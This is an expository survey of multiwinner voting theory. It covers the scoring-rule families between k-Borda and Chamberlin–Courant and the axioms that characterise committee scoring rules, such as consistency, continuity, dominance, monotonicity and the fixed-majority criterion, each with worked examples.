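For each voter, the k-Borda rule adds up the Borda points of every committee member, while the Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only those of the member the voter ranks highest. Many selections call for a compromise between the two. A computer science department drawing up a shortlist may want strong candidates but not five people with the same specialism. An airline wants a varied selection of films, but with more blockbusters than documentaries. *Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) studies several families of rules that do this.

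The simplest adds up the Borda points of each voter's t best members. With t = 1 this is Chamberlin–Courant, and with t = k it is k-Borda. The q-HarmonicBorda rules are also OWA-based, but their parameter q can take any value from zero up:

f(i₁, …, iₖ) = β(i₁) + β(i₂)/2^q + β(i₃)/3^q + … + β(iₖ)/k^q.

When q = 0, every committee member counts in full, as under k-Borda. As q grows, every weight except the first approaches zero, and the scores approach those of Chamberlin–Courant.

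In the twelve-voter election of the previous section, k-Borda elects {c, d} and Chamberlin–Courant elects {a, d}. Under {c, d}, the voters' favourite committee members have 39 Borda points in total, and their second-best members have 24. Under {a, d}, the totals are 40 and 10. The q-HarmonicBorda scores are therefore 39 + 24/2^q for {c, d} and 40 + 10/2^q for {a, d}. {c, d} wins until 2^q reaches 14, at q of about 3.8, and {a, d} wins for larger q.

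The ℓₚ-Borda rules combine the members' points in a different way:

f(i₁, …, iₖ) = (β(i₁)^p + β(i₂)^p + … + β(iₖ)^p)^(1/p), where p is at least 1.

This is the ℓₚ-norm, a standard measure of the size of a list of numbers. With p = 1 it is the sum, which gives k-Borda. As p grows it approaches the largest number in the list, which gives Chamberlin–Courant. In the twelve-voter election, {c, d} still wins at p = 4, but {a, d} wins at p = 5.

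With p = 2, two members worth 4 and 3 points together earn √(16 + 9) = 5. The first would earn 4 beside a member worth nothing, so the second adds only 1 point. This contribution depends on how good the first member is, so the ℓₚ-Borda rules are not decomposable for p above 1. Without the root, the formula would add up squared Borda points, and the rule would be weakly separable.

The p or q needed to approximate Chamberlin–Courant depends on the committee size, k. For any voter, a committee's ℓₚ score is at least the points of its best member and at most k^(1/p) times as much, so a Chamberlin–Courant winner achieves at least 1/k^(1/p) of the highest ℓₚ-Borda score. For a committee of 20, this guarantee is about 55 per cent at p = 5 and 94 per cent at p = 50. For q-HarmonicBorda, it is about 63 per cent at q = 2 and 96 per cent at q = 5. However, similar scores do not guarantee similar committees,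 since two committees with no members in common can have almost the same score.

*Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant* proves that, under q-HarmonicBorda, the set of winning committees in any given election stops changing once q is large enough, and that it then contains only Chamberlin–Courant winners. This follows because the order of any two committees' scores can reverse at most k − 1 times as q rises. The set also stops changing once q is close enough to zero, where it contains only k-Borda winners. For ℓₚ-Borda, the paper proves that every winner is a Chamberlin–Courant winner once p is large enough, but not that the set of winners stops changing.

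These limits can also break ties. Suppose two voters rank six candidates in opposite orders, a to f and f to a, and the committee has four seats. Under k-Borda, all 15 committees tie because every candidate has five points. Under Chamberlin–Courant, the six committees that contain both a and f tie. Every q-HarmonicBorda rule with q above 0, and every ℓₚ-Borda rule with p above 1, elects only {a, b, e, f}, which contains each voter's top two candidates.

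In 30,000 random elections with ten voters, ten candidates and four seats, the k-Borda rule returned 1.2 winning committees on average, while Chamberlin–Courant returned 2.1 on average and as many as 28 in a single election. The rules with q = 0.1 or p = 1.01, which are close to k-Borda, and those with q = 5 or p = 50, which are closer to Chamberlin–Courant, produced almost no ties and never more than two winning committees.

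## Which axioms characterise the whole class?

The families described above group rules by their formulas. Axioms describe how a rule behaves, so they also apply to rules that have no scoring function. Skowron and colleagues studied rules that rank all committees of size k from best to worst, with ties allowed. They proved that such a rule is a committee scoring rule if and only if it satisfies five axioms: anonymity, neutrality, consistency, continuity and committee dominance.

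The first four axioms come from a classic theorem about single candidates. Smith in 1973 and Young in 1974 independently proved that a method of ranking candidates satisfies them exactly when it scores each candidate by adding up points for their positions. In 1975, Young published a version for methods that only name the winner. His points lists could give a lower position more points than a higher one, so the theorem for committees needs a fifth axiom.

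### The five axioms

Let P and Q be profiles with no voters in common. P + Q is the merged profile, and nQ is n copies of Q. "S ≽ T at P" means the rule ranks committee S at least as high as committee T in P, and "S ≻ T at P" means it ranks S strictly higher.

- Anonymity: if two profiles contain the same rankings the same number of times, the rule ranks the committees identically in both. It does not matter who cast which ballot.
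- Neutrality: if σ renames the candidates, then S ≽ T at P exactly when σ(S) ≽ σ(T) at σ(P). Renaming the candidates on every ballot renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
- Consistency: if S ≽ T at P and S ≽ T at Q, then S ≽ T at P + Q. If S is strictly higher in at least one of the two, it is strictly higher at P + Q.
- Continuity: if S ≻ T at Q, then for every P there is a number n such that S ≻ T at P + nQ. A large enough group gets its way against any fixed opposition.
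- Committee dominance: if S's committee position dominates T's in every voter's ranking, then S ≽ T.

Committee scoring rules satisfy all five axioms, which is easy to check. Totals depend only on positions, which gives anonymity and neutrality. If S has at least as many points as T in each of two electorates, it has at least as many in the two combined. If S leads by 2 points in Q and trails by 100 in P, adding 51 copies of Q to P puts it ahead. Dominance is part of the definition of a scoring function. Proving that no other ranking rule satisfies all five is the difficult half of the theorem.

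Consistency is a strong axiom because it applies to each pair of committees separately. A weaker axiom, reinforcement, applies only when the two electorates produce the same complete ranking. Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings, satisfies reinforcement but not consistency. *Consistent ranking*, which deals with rankings of candidates rather than committees, characterises the bivariate scoring rules, a larger class that includes Kemeny's rule and the single-winner scoring rules. It uses two milder consistency conditions, one for changes in the electorate and one for changes in the set of candidates.

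### What each axiom excludes

If the chair's ballot counts twice, the rule is not anonymous. A rule that doubles every ballot ranking a particular candidate first is anonymous, because anyone can cast such a ballot, but it is not neutral. Suppose k is 2 and a k-Borda election doubles every ballot with a on top. One voter ranks the candidates a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, c. Then {a, c} scores 5 and {b, c} scores 4. Exchanging the names a and b leaves the same two rankings, so a neutral rule would have to rank these two committees equally.

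A rule that gives i − 1 points for rank i, so that last place gets the most, fails only dominance. It ranks the voters' least favourite committee first, which the other four axioms allow because none of them requires a rule to favour the top of a ballot over the bottom.

Dominance looks hard to object to, but Monroe's rule, under which each member must represent an equal share of the voters, violates it. Suppose two voters elect two of five candidates:

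- One voter ranks them s, t, x, s′, t′.
- The other ranks them s, t′, x, s′, t.

Both voters have {s, s′} in position (1, 4) and {t, t′} in position (2, 5), so {s, s′} dominates. Under Monroe's rule, only one voter can be represented by s. The other is represented by s′, for a total of 4 + 1 = 5 Borda points. With {t, t′}, each voter is represented by their second choice, for a total of 6. Whether this counts against Monroe's rule or against the axiom depends on what representation means, since {s, s′} is better if both voters can be content with the same member, but {t, t′} is better if each member has time for only one voter.

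Continuity excludes rules in which one consideration is infinitely more important than another. For example, a rule that ranks committees by their k-Borda scores and breaks ties by their SNTV scores fails continuity but satisfies the other four axioms. If one voter ranks four candidates a, c, b, d and another ranks them c, b, d, a, the committees {a, d} and {b, d} tie with 4 Borda points each, and {a, d} wins the tie-break because a has a first place. A third voter who ranks them c, b, a, d gives {b, d} one more point than {a, d}. {b, d} then stays ahead by that one point, however many copies of the first two voters are added.

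Ranking committees by their worst-off voter, as in the Chamberlin–Courant variant described earlier, fails both consistency and continuity. A voter with the ranking a, c, b, d gives {a, b} 3 points and {b, c} 2. A voter with the ranking d, b, a, c gives both committees 2, because b is the best member of each. With only the first voter, {a, b} is ahead, and with only the second, the committees tie, so a consistent rule would put {a, b} ahead when both vote. But the lowest score is 2 for both committees, so they tie. They would still tie if a million more voters shared the first voter's ranking, which violates continuity.

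This rule becomes consistent if it breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off voter, then the third-worst-off, and so on. It still violates continuity, because one voter's loss at the bottom of the scale outweighs any number of voters' gains higher up. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) describes continuity as an axiom that typically excludes only certain ways of breaking ties. This fits the k-Borda example, but here continuity excludes a serious view of fairness, on which the worst-off come first however few they are.

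The theorem depends most on consistency. Skowron and colleagues defend this axiom by arguing that giving it up would mean treating large and small societies differently. Monroe's rule, which assigns each committee member an equal number of voters, shows a case where one might want to. Suppose two voters rank four candidates a, c, d, b, and the committee has two seats. Under {a, b}, one voter is represented by a and the other by b, for a total of 3 Borda points. Under {c, d} the total is also 3. The same tie arises among two other voters who rank the candidates b, c, d, a. When all four vote together, a can represent the first pair and b the second, so {a, b} scores 12 against 6 for {c, d}. No consistent rule can behave this way, because committees that tie in two separate electorates must also tie when the electorates are merged.

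### Why Young's argument breaks

Young's proof uses the fact that renaming candidates can turn any pair of candidates into any other, so a neutral rule must compare a with b in the same way as c with d. But renaming cannot turn every pair of committees into every other. For example, {a, b} and {a, c} share a member, while {a, b} and {c, d} share none. Neutrality therefore does not constrain how a rule's treatment of overlapping committees relates to its treatment of disjoint ones. With five seats and at least ten candidates, two different committees can share from zero to four members, which gives five kinds of comparison that neutrality leaves unconnected.

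Skowron and colleagues deal with this by first proving a theorem about a much larger class of rules. A decision rule determines, for any two committees, whether one is better or the two are equal, but these comparisons need not form a ranking. A decision scoring rule is a decision rule that assigns points to ordered pairs of committees. If a voter has S in position I and T in position J, the pair (S, T) receives d(I, J) points, where d(J, I) = −d(I, J). S beats T if the pair's total over all voters is positive, and S and T tie if it is zero.

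Every committee scoring rule is of this kind, with d(I, J) = f(I) − f(J). So is majority comparison, in which each voter gives one point to the committee they prefer, regardless of the size of the difference. Majority comparison can produce cycles. Suppose three voters have the rankings a > b > c > d, b > c > a > d, and c > a > b > d, and each prefers the committee whose best member they rank higher. Then {a, d} beats {b, d}, {b, d} beats {c, d}, and {c, d} beats {a, d}, each by two votes to one.

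A decision rule is a decision scoring rule if and only if it is anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous. The theorem for this larger class does not require a dominance axiom.

The proof has to recover the points d from a rule known only to satisfy the axioms. It first shows that the comparison between S and T depends only on the positions the two committees hold in each ranking, so swapping two candidates who both belong only to S, or who are both outside S and T, makes no difference. It then takes a ranking that by itself puts S ahead of T and uses a voter with S and T in those positions as the unit. The strength of any other ballot is the number of unit voters needed to balance it.

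For example, suppose the unknown rule is k-Borda, a unit voter gives S one point more than T, and another kind of voter gives T three points more than S. Then y unit voters lose to x of the others if y/x is below 3 and win if it is above 3. This threshold is the strength of the second kind of ballot, and continuity ensures that it exists. Exchanging other ballots for unit voters at these rates reduces any election to two groups, one favouring S and one favouring T, and the larger group wins.

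Continuity is needed again when the total is exactly zero. Suppose T were ahead in such a profile. Adding one unit voter to any number of copies of the profile makes the total positive, so S would be ahead. But by continuity, T would still be ahead if there were enough copies, which is a contradiction.

The procedure works separately for each number of shared members, so it can produce five unrelated functions d for committees of five. The steps so far also don't rule out circular results.

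### From ties to a scoring function

The second half of the proof is largely geometry and adds the requirement that the rule produce a ranking. Under anonymity, a profile is a list of how many voters have each ranking. Five candidates can be ranked in 5! = 120 ways, so the twelve-voter election used earlier becomes a list of 120 numbers: 5, 4, 3 and 117 zeros.

It helps to allow fractional and negative numbers of voters too. If every possible ranking occurs once, all committees tie by symmetry, and adding such a set of voters to an election does not change the result. Subtracting a voter therefore has the same effect as adding one voter with each of the other 119 rankings. Multiplying every number by the same positive amount does not change the result either. With these numbers allowed, profiles form a 120-dimensional space. By the theorem on decision scoring rules, the profiles in which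 S and T tie are the solutions of one linear equation, unless the rule always declares them tied. These profiles form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, which separates the profiles that favour S from those that favour T.

The remaining step is to find a single scoring function that produces all these hyperplanes. Skowron and colleagues start with two committees, S and T, that differ in one member. For each committee position, they subtract the number of voters who have T there from the number who have S there. With two seats and five candidates, there are ten differences, which add up to zero. They prove that if all ten are zero, S and T must tie.

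The proof of this step relies on symmetric profiles. For example, suppose three voters have the rankings a > c > b, b > a > c, and c > b > a. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a gives the same three rankings, but turns {a, b} into {b, c}, {b, c} into {a, c}, and {a, c} into {a, b}. If the rule ranked {a, b} above {b, c}, then by neutrality it would also rank {b, c} above {a, c} and {a, c} above {a, b}. A ranking cannot contain such a cycle, so the three committees tie.

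With five candidates and two seats, the profiles in which all ten differences are zero form a space of 111 dimensions. Skowron and colleagues show that 111 symmetric profiles span it. They construct these profiles by induction, starting from the single-winner case, which Young had settled, and adding one candidate and one seat at a time. Since S and T tie in every symmetric profile, consistency implies they also tie in every combination of these profiles.

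The comparison between the two committees therefore depends only on the ten differences. By consistency, mixing two profiles that favour S gives another profile that favours S, so the region where S wins is convex. The region where T wins is its mirror image. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat boundary separates two such regions. Its equation has one coefficient for each committee position, and these coefficients are the points f(I). Continuity makes every profile on the boundary a tie. Committee dominance ensures that better positions never get fewer points.

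The proof must still handle committees that differ in more than one member. To compare {a, b} with {c, d}, it uses {b, c}, which differs from each of them in one member. In every profile where {b, c} ties with both, {a, b} and {c, d} also tie with each other, because the rule produces a ranking. Their scores under f are also equal. But these profiles satisfy two linear equations, so they usually have one dimension too few to fill the hyperplane on which {a, b} and {c, d} tie. The proof therefore needs one more profile, in which {a, b} and {c, d} tie but {b, c} does not tie with them.

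Two ballots can supply the missing dimension, which makes the hyperplane where the rule declares a tie the same as the one where the scores are equal. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, e, d and another ranks them d, c, b, e, a. Exchanging a with d and b with c swaps the two ballots, so a neutral rule must declare {a, b} and {c, d} tied. Under k-Borda, both committees score 9, while {b, c} scores 10.

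For some scoring functions, mirror-image ballots never separate {b, c} from the other two committees. A tie between {a, b} and {b, c} then always brings a tie with {c, d}, so no dimension is missing. The result extends by induction to committees that differ in more members. Each step uses a third committee that shares more members with each of the two than they share with each other. A rule could still match the scores on every tie but prefer the committee with the lower score. Applying dominance to a ballot on which one committee dominates the other rules this out.

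### Rules that name only winners

A department choosing whom to interview needs one shortlist, not a ranking of all possible shortlists. The theorem assumes such a ranking, and its consistency axiom restricts how the rule orders even committees that cannot win. Skowron and colleagues reply that, with so many committees, a short procedure for comparing any two of them is the natural counterpart of a method that ranks single candidates. This justifies studying ranking rules, but it does not show that the same axioms suffice when a rule only selects winners.

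The axioms are easy to translate. If W(P) is the set of winning committees in P, consistency becomes W(P + Q) = W(P) ∩ W(Q) whenever the two sets have a committee in common. Continuity becomes the condition that, for large enough n, all winners in P + nQ are also winners in Q. These axioms provide less information for a proof because they don't directly restrict how two losing committees compare.

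For single winners, Young's 1975 theorem shows that anonymity, neutrality and the winners-only forms of consistency and continuity are enough to characterise the scoring rules. *Optimal Voting* (2026) applies this theorem to show that a rule that maximises expected social welfare is a scoring rule. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, showed that the ballots need not be rankings, and *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) used this to extend the result to voters who leave some candidates uncompared.

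*Variable-population voting rules* (Pivato, 2011) drops continuity too. The scores then need not be ordinary numbers and can come from any system whose elements can be added and ordered, including systems where one quantity is infinitely larger than another. Similarly, k-Borda with ties broken by SNTV is a scoring rule if scores can be pairs of numbers, compared by Borda points and then, if those are equal, by first-place votes.

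These results do not become a theorem about committees if each committee is treated as a single alternative. Under the usual neutrality axiom, any two alternatives can be swapped while the rest stay fixed. But with four candidates and two seats, no renaming of candidates swaps {a, b} and {c, d} while keeping the other four committees fixed. Young's proof needs such swaps, so it does not carry over directly, whether the rule selects winning committees or ranks all of them.

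The most progress has come from approval ballots. A scoring rule for these ballots gives a committee f(x, y) points from a voter who approves y candidates, of whom x are on the committee, and more approved members never earn fewer points. Lackner and Skowron proved that a rule that ranks committees is such a scoring rule exactly when it is anonymous, neutral, consistent, continuous and weakly efficient. Weak efficiency, which takes the place of dominance, means that replacing a member whom nobody approves never makes a committee worse. Their proof uses the theorem on ranked ballots.

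In 2021, Lackner and Skowron tried to extend this to rules that only name winners. They needed an extra condition, 2-Nonimposition, which requires that for any two committees, some profile makes exactly those two win. They planned to use such profiles to compare committees that would otherwise both lose, build a ranking from the comparisons, and apply the earlier theorem. The condition excludes approval voting, which elects the k candidates with the most approvals, because whenever two disjoint committees both win, other committees win too, as explained earlier for Bloc.

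Dong and Lederer (2023), in *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, found a gap in that proof. It never shows that the comparisons are transitive, so they might not form a ranking. The gap is serious because, on ranked ballots, transitivity separates committee scoring rules from the far larger class of decision scoring rules. They report that closing the gap "seems surprisingly difficult".

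Dong and Lederer therefore characterised two large families directly. The first is Thiele's rules, where the points a voter gives a committee depend only on how many of its members the voter approves. The second consists of rules that add up approvals but may weight each ballot by the number of candidates approved on it. In satisfaction approval voting, for example, each voter divides one point equally among the approved candidates. They say that every approval scoring rule in the literature belongs to one of these families. Both theorems assume anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity, but they differ in their other axioms.

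| Family | Additional axioms | A rule that fails only the family's distinctive axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Thiele's rules | independence of losers | satisfaction approval voting |
| Approvals weighted by ballot length | choice set convexity, weak efficiency | any of Thiele's rules except approval voting (and the rule under which all committees tie) |

Independence of losers means that a winning committee still wins if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it. Satisfaction approval voting fails this axiom. Suppose there is one seat, two voters approve a and c, and a third approves only b. All three candidates tie with one point each. If one of the first two voters stops approving c, that voter's whole point goes to a, who then wins alone with 1½ points, so b loses although nobody's opinion of b has changed.

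Choice set convexity requires that if two committees win, so does every committee that contains all their shared members and fills its remaining seats with other members of either committee. Ties behave this way when candidates are scored separately. Dong and Lederer consider the axiom reasonable for hiring people into independent jobs. If {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} are both good enough, it would be odd to reject {1, 2, 4}.

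Their proofs also use hyperplanes, but without building a ranking. Each committee has a region of profiles where it wins, and the hyperplanes separate these regions in pairs. For two committees that differ in several members, the proofs replace one member at a time and show that the boundaries at each step determine the boundary between the first and last committee. This replacement serves the same purpose as the third committee in the proof for ranked ballots.

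Their theorems cover only two families of approval scoring rules, not the whole class, and do not cover ranked ballots. For ranked ballots, Dong and Lederer noted in 2023 that the known results were the theorem on rankings of committees and partial characterisations that assume a committee scoring rule from the start. Other winners-only work addresses different classes. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* uses ranked ballots and shows that, among rules that build a committee one member at a time, only those that repeatedly apply a Serial Veto rule, a type of single-winner method, satisfy its veto condition. *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules* (Dong and Lederer, 2023) covers the one-at-a-time versions of approval scoring rules.

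Any rule for ranked ballots that elects the committees with the highest total under some scoring function satisfies the winners-only versions of all five axioms, and this is straightforward to prove. The converse, that every winners-only rule satisfying these axioms has such a scoring function, is unproved.

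## Which axioms single out particular families and rules?

Every committee scoring rule satisfies the five axioms that characterise the class, so those axioms can't help us choose between k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant. For that we need axioms that only some of the rules satisfy. Several of these concern how the result may change when one voter moves a winning candidate up one place.

### When a winner rises on one ballot

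Every committee scoring rule satisfies candidate monotonicity, which means that if a candidate c belongs to a winning committee W and one voter moves c up one place, c still belongs to some winning committee. On the changed ballot, a committee containing c moves to a better position, or keeps the same one if c overtook another member, so the score of W doesn't fall. A committee without c keeps its position, or moves to a worse one if it contains the candidate c overtook, so its score doesn't rise. W still scores at least as much as every committee without c, so some winning committee contains c.

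The new winning committee may differ from the old one, though. Suppose 24 voters, one for each possible order, rank four candidates for two seats. By symmetry, all six committees tie with 56 points each under Chamberlin–Courant. The voter with the ranking a, b, c, d then moves c above b. The committee {a, c} stays at 56, because a represents this voter either way. The committee {c, d} rises to 57, because this voter now ranks its representative, c, second instead of third. Moving c up therefore makes {c, d} the only winner, and {a, c} loses even though it contains c.

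### Keeping the whole committee

This would look odd on a shortlist. If a and c were both good enough to interview, and one judge now thinks better of c and no worse of a, both should still be good enough. Non-crossing monotonicity requires a winning committee W to keep winning when one voter moves a member of W up one place, past a candidate outside W.

The axiom excludes moves in which one committee member overtakes another, because even k-Borda would fail it otherwise. In the 24-voter election, moving c past b leaves {b, c} in position (2, 3) on that ballot, while {a, c} gains a Borda point. The committee {b, c} then loses even though c has risen.

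Faliszewski and colleagues prove that a committee scoring rule is non-crossing monotone if and only if it is weakly separable, meaning that it scores each candidate separately and selects the top k. To see why weakly separable rules have this property, suppose a voter moves c, a member of a winning committee W, from rank p to rank p − 1, past a candidate d who is not in W. Then c gains γ(p − 1) − γ(p) points and d loses the same number. No committee gains more than those that contain c but not d, and W is one of them, so W still wins.

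The proof of the converse uses an election in which every possible ranking occurs once, so that all committees tie. If the candidate at rank p on one ballot moves up one place, non-crossing monotonicity requires every committee that contains this candidate but not the one directly above to remain a winner. These committees must therefore all gain the same number of points. So the gain from moving a member from rank p to p − 1, written h(p), depends only on p and not on the ranks of the other members.

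The points list γ follows from these gains. Set γ(p − 1) = γ(p) + h(p), and choose γ(m) so that the members' points add up correctly for the worst committee position. Every other position can be reached from the worst one in single steps, moving the best member first. With four candidates and two seats, for example, the steps from (3, 4) to (1, 2) give

f(1, 2) = f(3, 4) + h(3) + h(2) + h(4) + h(3).

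The sum γ(1) + γ(2) exceeds γ(3) + γ(4) by the same amount, so a committee's score is the total of its members' points.

For a department that has already decided to use a committee scoring rule, this is a strong result. If it wants the whole list to survive an improvement by one of its members, it has to score applicants separately. But the theorem doesn't say how many points each place should earn. SNTV, Bloc and k-Borda all pass, and so does a rule that gives one point for every place except last. (Requiring that a longer list contain the shorter one narrows the choice further, to separable rules.)

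The theorem also doesn't show that every non-crossing monotone rule is a committee scoring rule. For example, the rule that elects the k candidates who win the most head-to-head majority contests is non-crossing monotone but is not a committee scoring rule. When c overtakes d on a ballot, only the contest between c and d can change, and only in c's favour, so a winning committee with c and without d still wins.

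The axiom has little appeal for choosing a film programme. The passenger with the ranking a, b, c, d will watch a if it is available, so liking c more adds nothing to the value of {a, c}. It does add to the value of {c, d}, and the Chamberlin–Courant score reflects that difference.

### Moving the best-ranked members

Weaker versions of the axiom allow for this. A rule is prefix monotone if, for any t, a winning committee W still wins after one voter moves their t highest-ranked members of W up one place each. Every non-crossing monotone rule is prefix monotone, since the voter could move these members one at a time, starting with the best, without any of them overtaking another. Chamberlin–Courant is also prefix monotone. The change that defeated {a, c} above moved the voter's second-best member but not their best, so prefix monotonicity does not cover it.

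Faliszewski and colleagues show that a prefix-monotone committee scoring rule must be decomposable, with a separate points list for the best member, the second best and so on. The proof again uses the election with every possible ranking. Moving a committee's best t members has the same effect as moving its best t − 1 members and then the t-th. Comparing the two changes isolates the gain from moving the t-th member, and this gain depends only on t and that member's rank. These gains define the t-th points list, just as h defined γ.

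The converse fails for k-approval Chamberlin–Courant, which gives a committee one point for each voter with a member in their top k. This rule is decomposable but not prefix monotone. In the election with 24 voters and two seats, every committee has 20 points, so {b, c} is among the winners. Suppose the voter with the ranking a, b, c, d moves both b and c up one place, which gives b, c, a, d. The committee {b, c} stays at 20 points because this voter already gave it one. But {c, d} had no member in the voter's top two and now has one, so it wins alone with 21 points.

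Two conditions on the points lists γ₁, …, γₖ are together enough for a decomposable rule to be prefix monotone:

- Within each list, the drop from one rank to the next never gets larger further down the ranking.
- At any given rank, the list for a better-placed member drops at least as much as the list for a worse-placed one.

Borda points drop by one at every rank, so Chamberlin–Courant and all the q-HarmonicBorda rules between it and k-Borda meet both conditions. The conditions are not necessary for prefix monotonicity. Bloc violates the first, because its points stay the same down to rank k and then drop, but it is prefix monotone because it is weakly separable.

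It is hard to think of a committee whose purpose calls for prefix monotonicity, and Faliszewski and colleagues say that it lacks the clear interpretation of non-crossing monotonicity. Prefix monotonicity is more useful as a step towards a theorem about representation. Faliszewski and colleagues also left open which axioms characterise the OWA-based rules.

### Covering every first choice

Top-member monotonicity is the case t = 1: if a voter moves their favourite member of a winning committee up one place, the committee still wins. Within the class, this forces the scoring function into the form

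f(i₁, …, iₖ) = γ(i₁) + g(i₂, …, iₖ),

so that the best member's contribution is separate from everyone else's. To get rid of g altogether, Faliszewski and colleagues add narrow-top consistency. Suppose all the first places in an election go to a set of at most k candidates, each of whom has at least one. Then every winning committee must contain the whole set.

Chamberlin–Courant satisfies this axiom because such a committee gives every voter their first choice. k-Borda violates it, for example, when one voter ranks four candidates a, c, d, b and another ranks them b, c, d, a. The axiom requires the committee {a, b}, but c has 4 Borda points and a and b have 3 each, so k-Borda elects c and either a or b.

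Together, the two axioms characterise the representation-focused rules, which count only each voter's best-ranked member. Faliszewski and colleagues state this for the whole family, but it holds only if first place earns strictly more than second. Under k-approval Chamberlin–Courant with k = 2, for example, the two places earn the same. If every voter ranks a first and b second, a committee of b and any candidate other than a ties with the committees that contain a, so narrow-top consistency fails.

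To see why the axioms rule out everything else, suppose W and W′ have the same best-ranked member on some ballot, but W earns more points from that ballot because of its other members. Top-member monotonicity lets us move the shared member to first place without changing the difference in points. We then take many copies of this ballot and, for each member of W′, add one voter who ranks that member first. Every voter now ranks a member of W′ first, and each member of W′ is ranked first at least once, so W′ must win. But with enough copies, W has more points than W′, which is a contradiction. The other members therefore cannot affect the score.

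Narrow-top consistency applies only to elections in which very few candidates are ranked first, but it has large consequences. A scoring rule uses the same points in every election, so a requirement in this extreme case restricts the points used in all elections.

The requirement is also demanding. With two seats, if 999 voters rank a first and one voter ranks b first, b must get the second seat, even if the other 999 all rank b last. This is reasonable for a film programme, where the 999 lose nothing if the second slot goes to b, but hard to defend for a shortlist or a parliament. The theorem also does not distinguish Borda points from squared Borda points, or from any other list of points in which first place scores more than second, so it characterises the family that includes Chamberlin–Courant and not the rule itself.

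When k is at least 2, SNTV is the only nontrivial rule that is both weakly separable and representation-focused. It is therefore the only committee scoring rule that satisfies both non-crossing monotonicity and narrow-top consistency.

### When a majority agrees on k candidates

Plurality is the only single-winner scoring rule that always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. In 1993 Debord proposed a version of this requirement for committees of size k, now known as the fixed-majority criterion. It requires that if more than half the voters have the same k candidates in their top k places, in any order, those candidates form the only winning committee.

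k-Borda fails it. Suppose two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, one ranks them z, x, w, y, and there are two seats. Two of the three voters have x and y on top, but the Borda scores are 8 for x, 5 for z and 4 for y, so {x, z} wins.

The same two ballots show what the criterion demands of a scoring function. Let n + 1 voters cast the ballot x, y, z, w and n voters cast the ballot z, x, w, y. The score of {x, y} minus the score of {x, z} is

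f(1, 2) − f(1, 3) − n × [f(1, 3) − f(2, 4)].

If (1, 3) received more points than (2, 4), this would be negative for large n, and the majority's committee would lose. So the two positions must receive the same number of points. The positions (1, 4) and (2, 3) lie between them in the dominance order, so they must receive that number too. All four positions have exactly one member in the top two, so the points depend only on how many committee members a voter ranks in the top two.

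Faliszewski and colleagues prove this in general for elections with at least twice as many candidates as seats. Every committee scoring rule that meets the fixed-majority criterion is top-k-counting. Not every top-k-counting rule meets it, however. If g(x) is the number of points for x members in a voter's top k, the rule meets the criterion exactly when g is not constant and

g(k) − g(k − k₂) ≥ g(k₁ + k₂) − g(k₁)

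for all nonnegative whole numbers k₁ and k₂ with k₁ + k₂ ≤ k. In other words, the last k₂ members to complete a voter's top k must add at least as many points as any other k₂ consecutive members.

If a rival committee replaces k₂ of the majority's candidates, each majority voter gives it g(k) − g(k − k₂) fewer points than the majority's committee. The right-hand side of the condition describes how many more points a minority voter can give the rival. When the first difference is at least as large as the second, the majority's committee wins because the majority has more voters.

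The condition holds whenever g is convex, meaning that each additional member adds at least as much as the one before. Bloc and the Perfectionist rule, which rewards only a complete match with a voter's top k, both have convex functions. Some non-convex functions also meet the condition. With three seats, for example, the values 0, 1, 1, 2 meet it even though the second member adds less than the first. If each additional member adds less than the one before, as under top-k proportional approval, the condition fails.

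Adding non-crossing monotonicity leaves only Bloc, since Bloc is the only nontrivial rule that is both top-k-counting and weakly separable. How strongly this supports Bloc depends on whether a united majority should fill every seat. If 11 of 20 judges agree on the same five applicants, the other nine have no say under the fixed-majority criterion. In parliaments, this result led to the proportional methods of the 1890s. It may be acceptable for a shortlist, although a department might prefer to give the nine some influence.

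Faliszewski and colleagues also considered a version in which each member needs majority support, but not necessarily from the same majority. They rejected it because too many committees can qualify. If three voters rank the candidates a > b > c, a > c > b and b > c > a, each candidate is in two voters' top two, so all three possible committees of two qualify.

The table shows which rules satisfy the axioms discussed so far, when k is at least 2 and there are at least 2k candidates. All seven rules satisfy candidate monotonicity.

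| Rule | Non-crossing | Prefix | Top-member | Narrow-top | Fixed-majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bloc | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| k-Borda | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Chamberlin–Courant | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| k-approval Chamberlin–Courant | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Top-k proportional approval | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Perfectionist | no | no | no | no | yes |

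The Perfectionist rule fails even top-member monotonicity. If a voter with the ranking a, b, c, d moves c into second place, {a, c} gains a point because it now consists of the voter's top two candidates, but {c, d} gains nothing, although its highest-ranked member has risen.

### Another route from plurality

Gassi and Steffen start from a different characterisation of plurality, which Yeh published in 2008. Its axioms are anonymity, neutrality, consistency, efficiency and top-only. Efficiency means that a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate cannot win, and top-only means that nothing below first place affects the result. Gassi and Steffen adapt these two to committees:

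- k-efficiency: if every voter ranks a candidate below the same k others, that candidate cannot be on a best committee.
- Top-k only: the result depends only on which candidates are in each voter's top k, not on their order or on anything below them.

They also add continuity, and find that the axioms lead to top-k-counting rules that give a committee a strictly higher score for containing all of a voter's top k candidates than for containing only some of them. With a single voter, the candidate in place k + 1 is ranked below the same k others by everyone. A committee of the voter's top k − 1 and this candidate must therefore lose to the voter's top k, so the full match must score higher.

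Gassi and Steffen define their rules by a function that compares two committees on each ballot. The theorem of Skowron and colleagues implies that all of these rules are committee scoring rules, although Gassi and Steffen say that some may not be. The theorem applies because they require each rule to rank all committees and their definition guarantees committee dominance.

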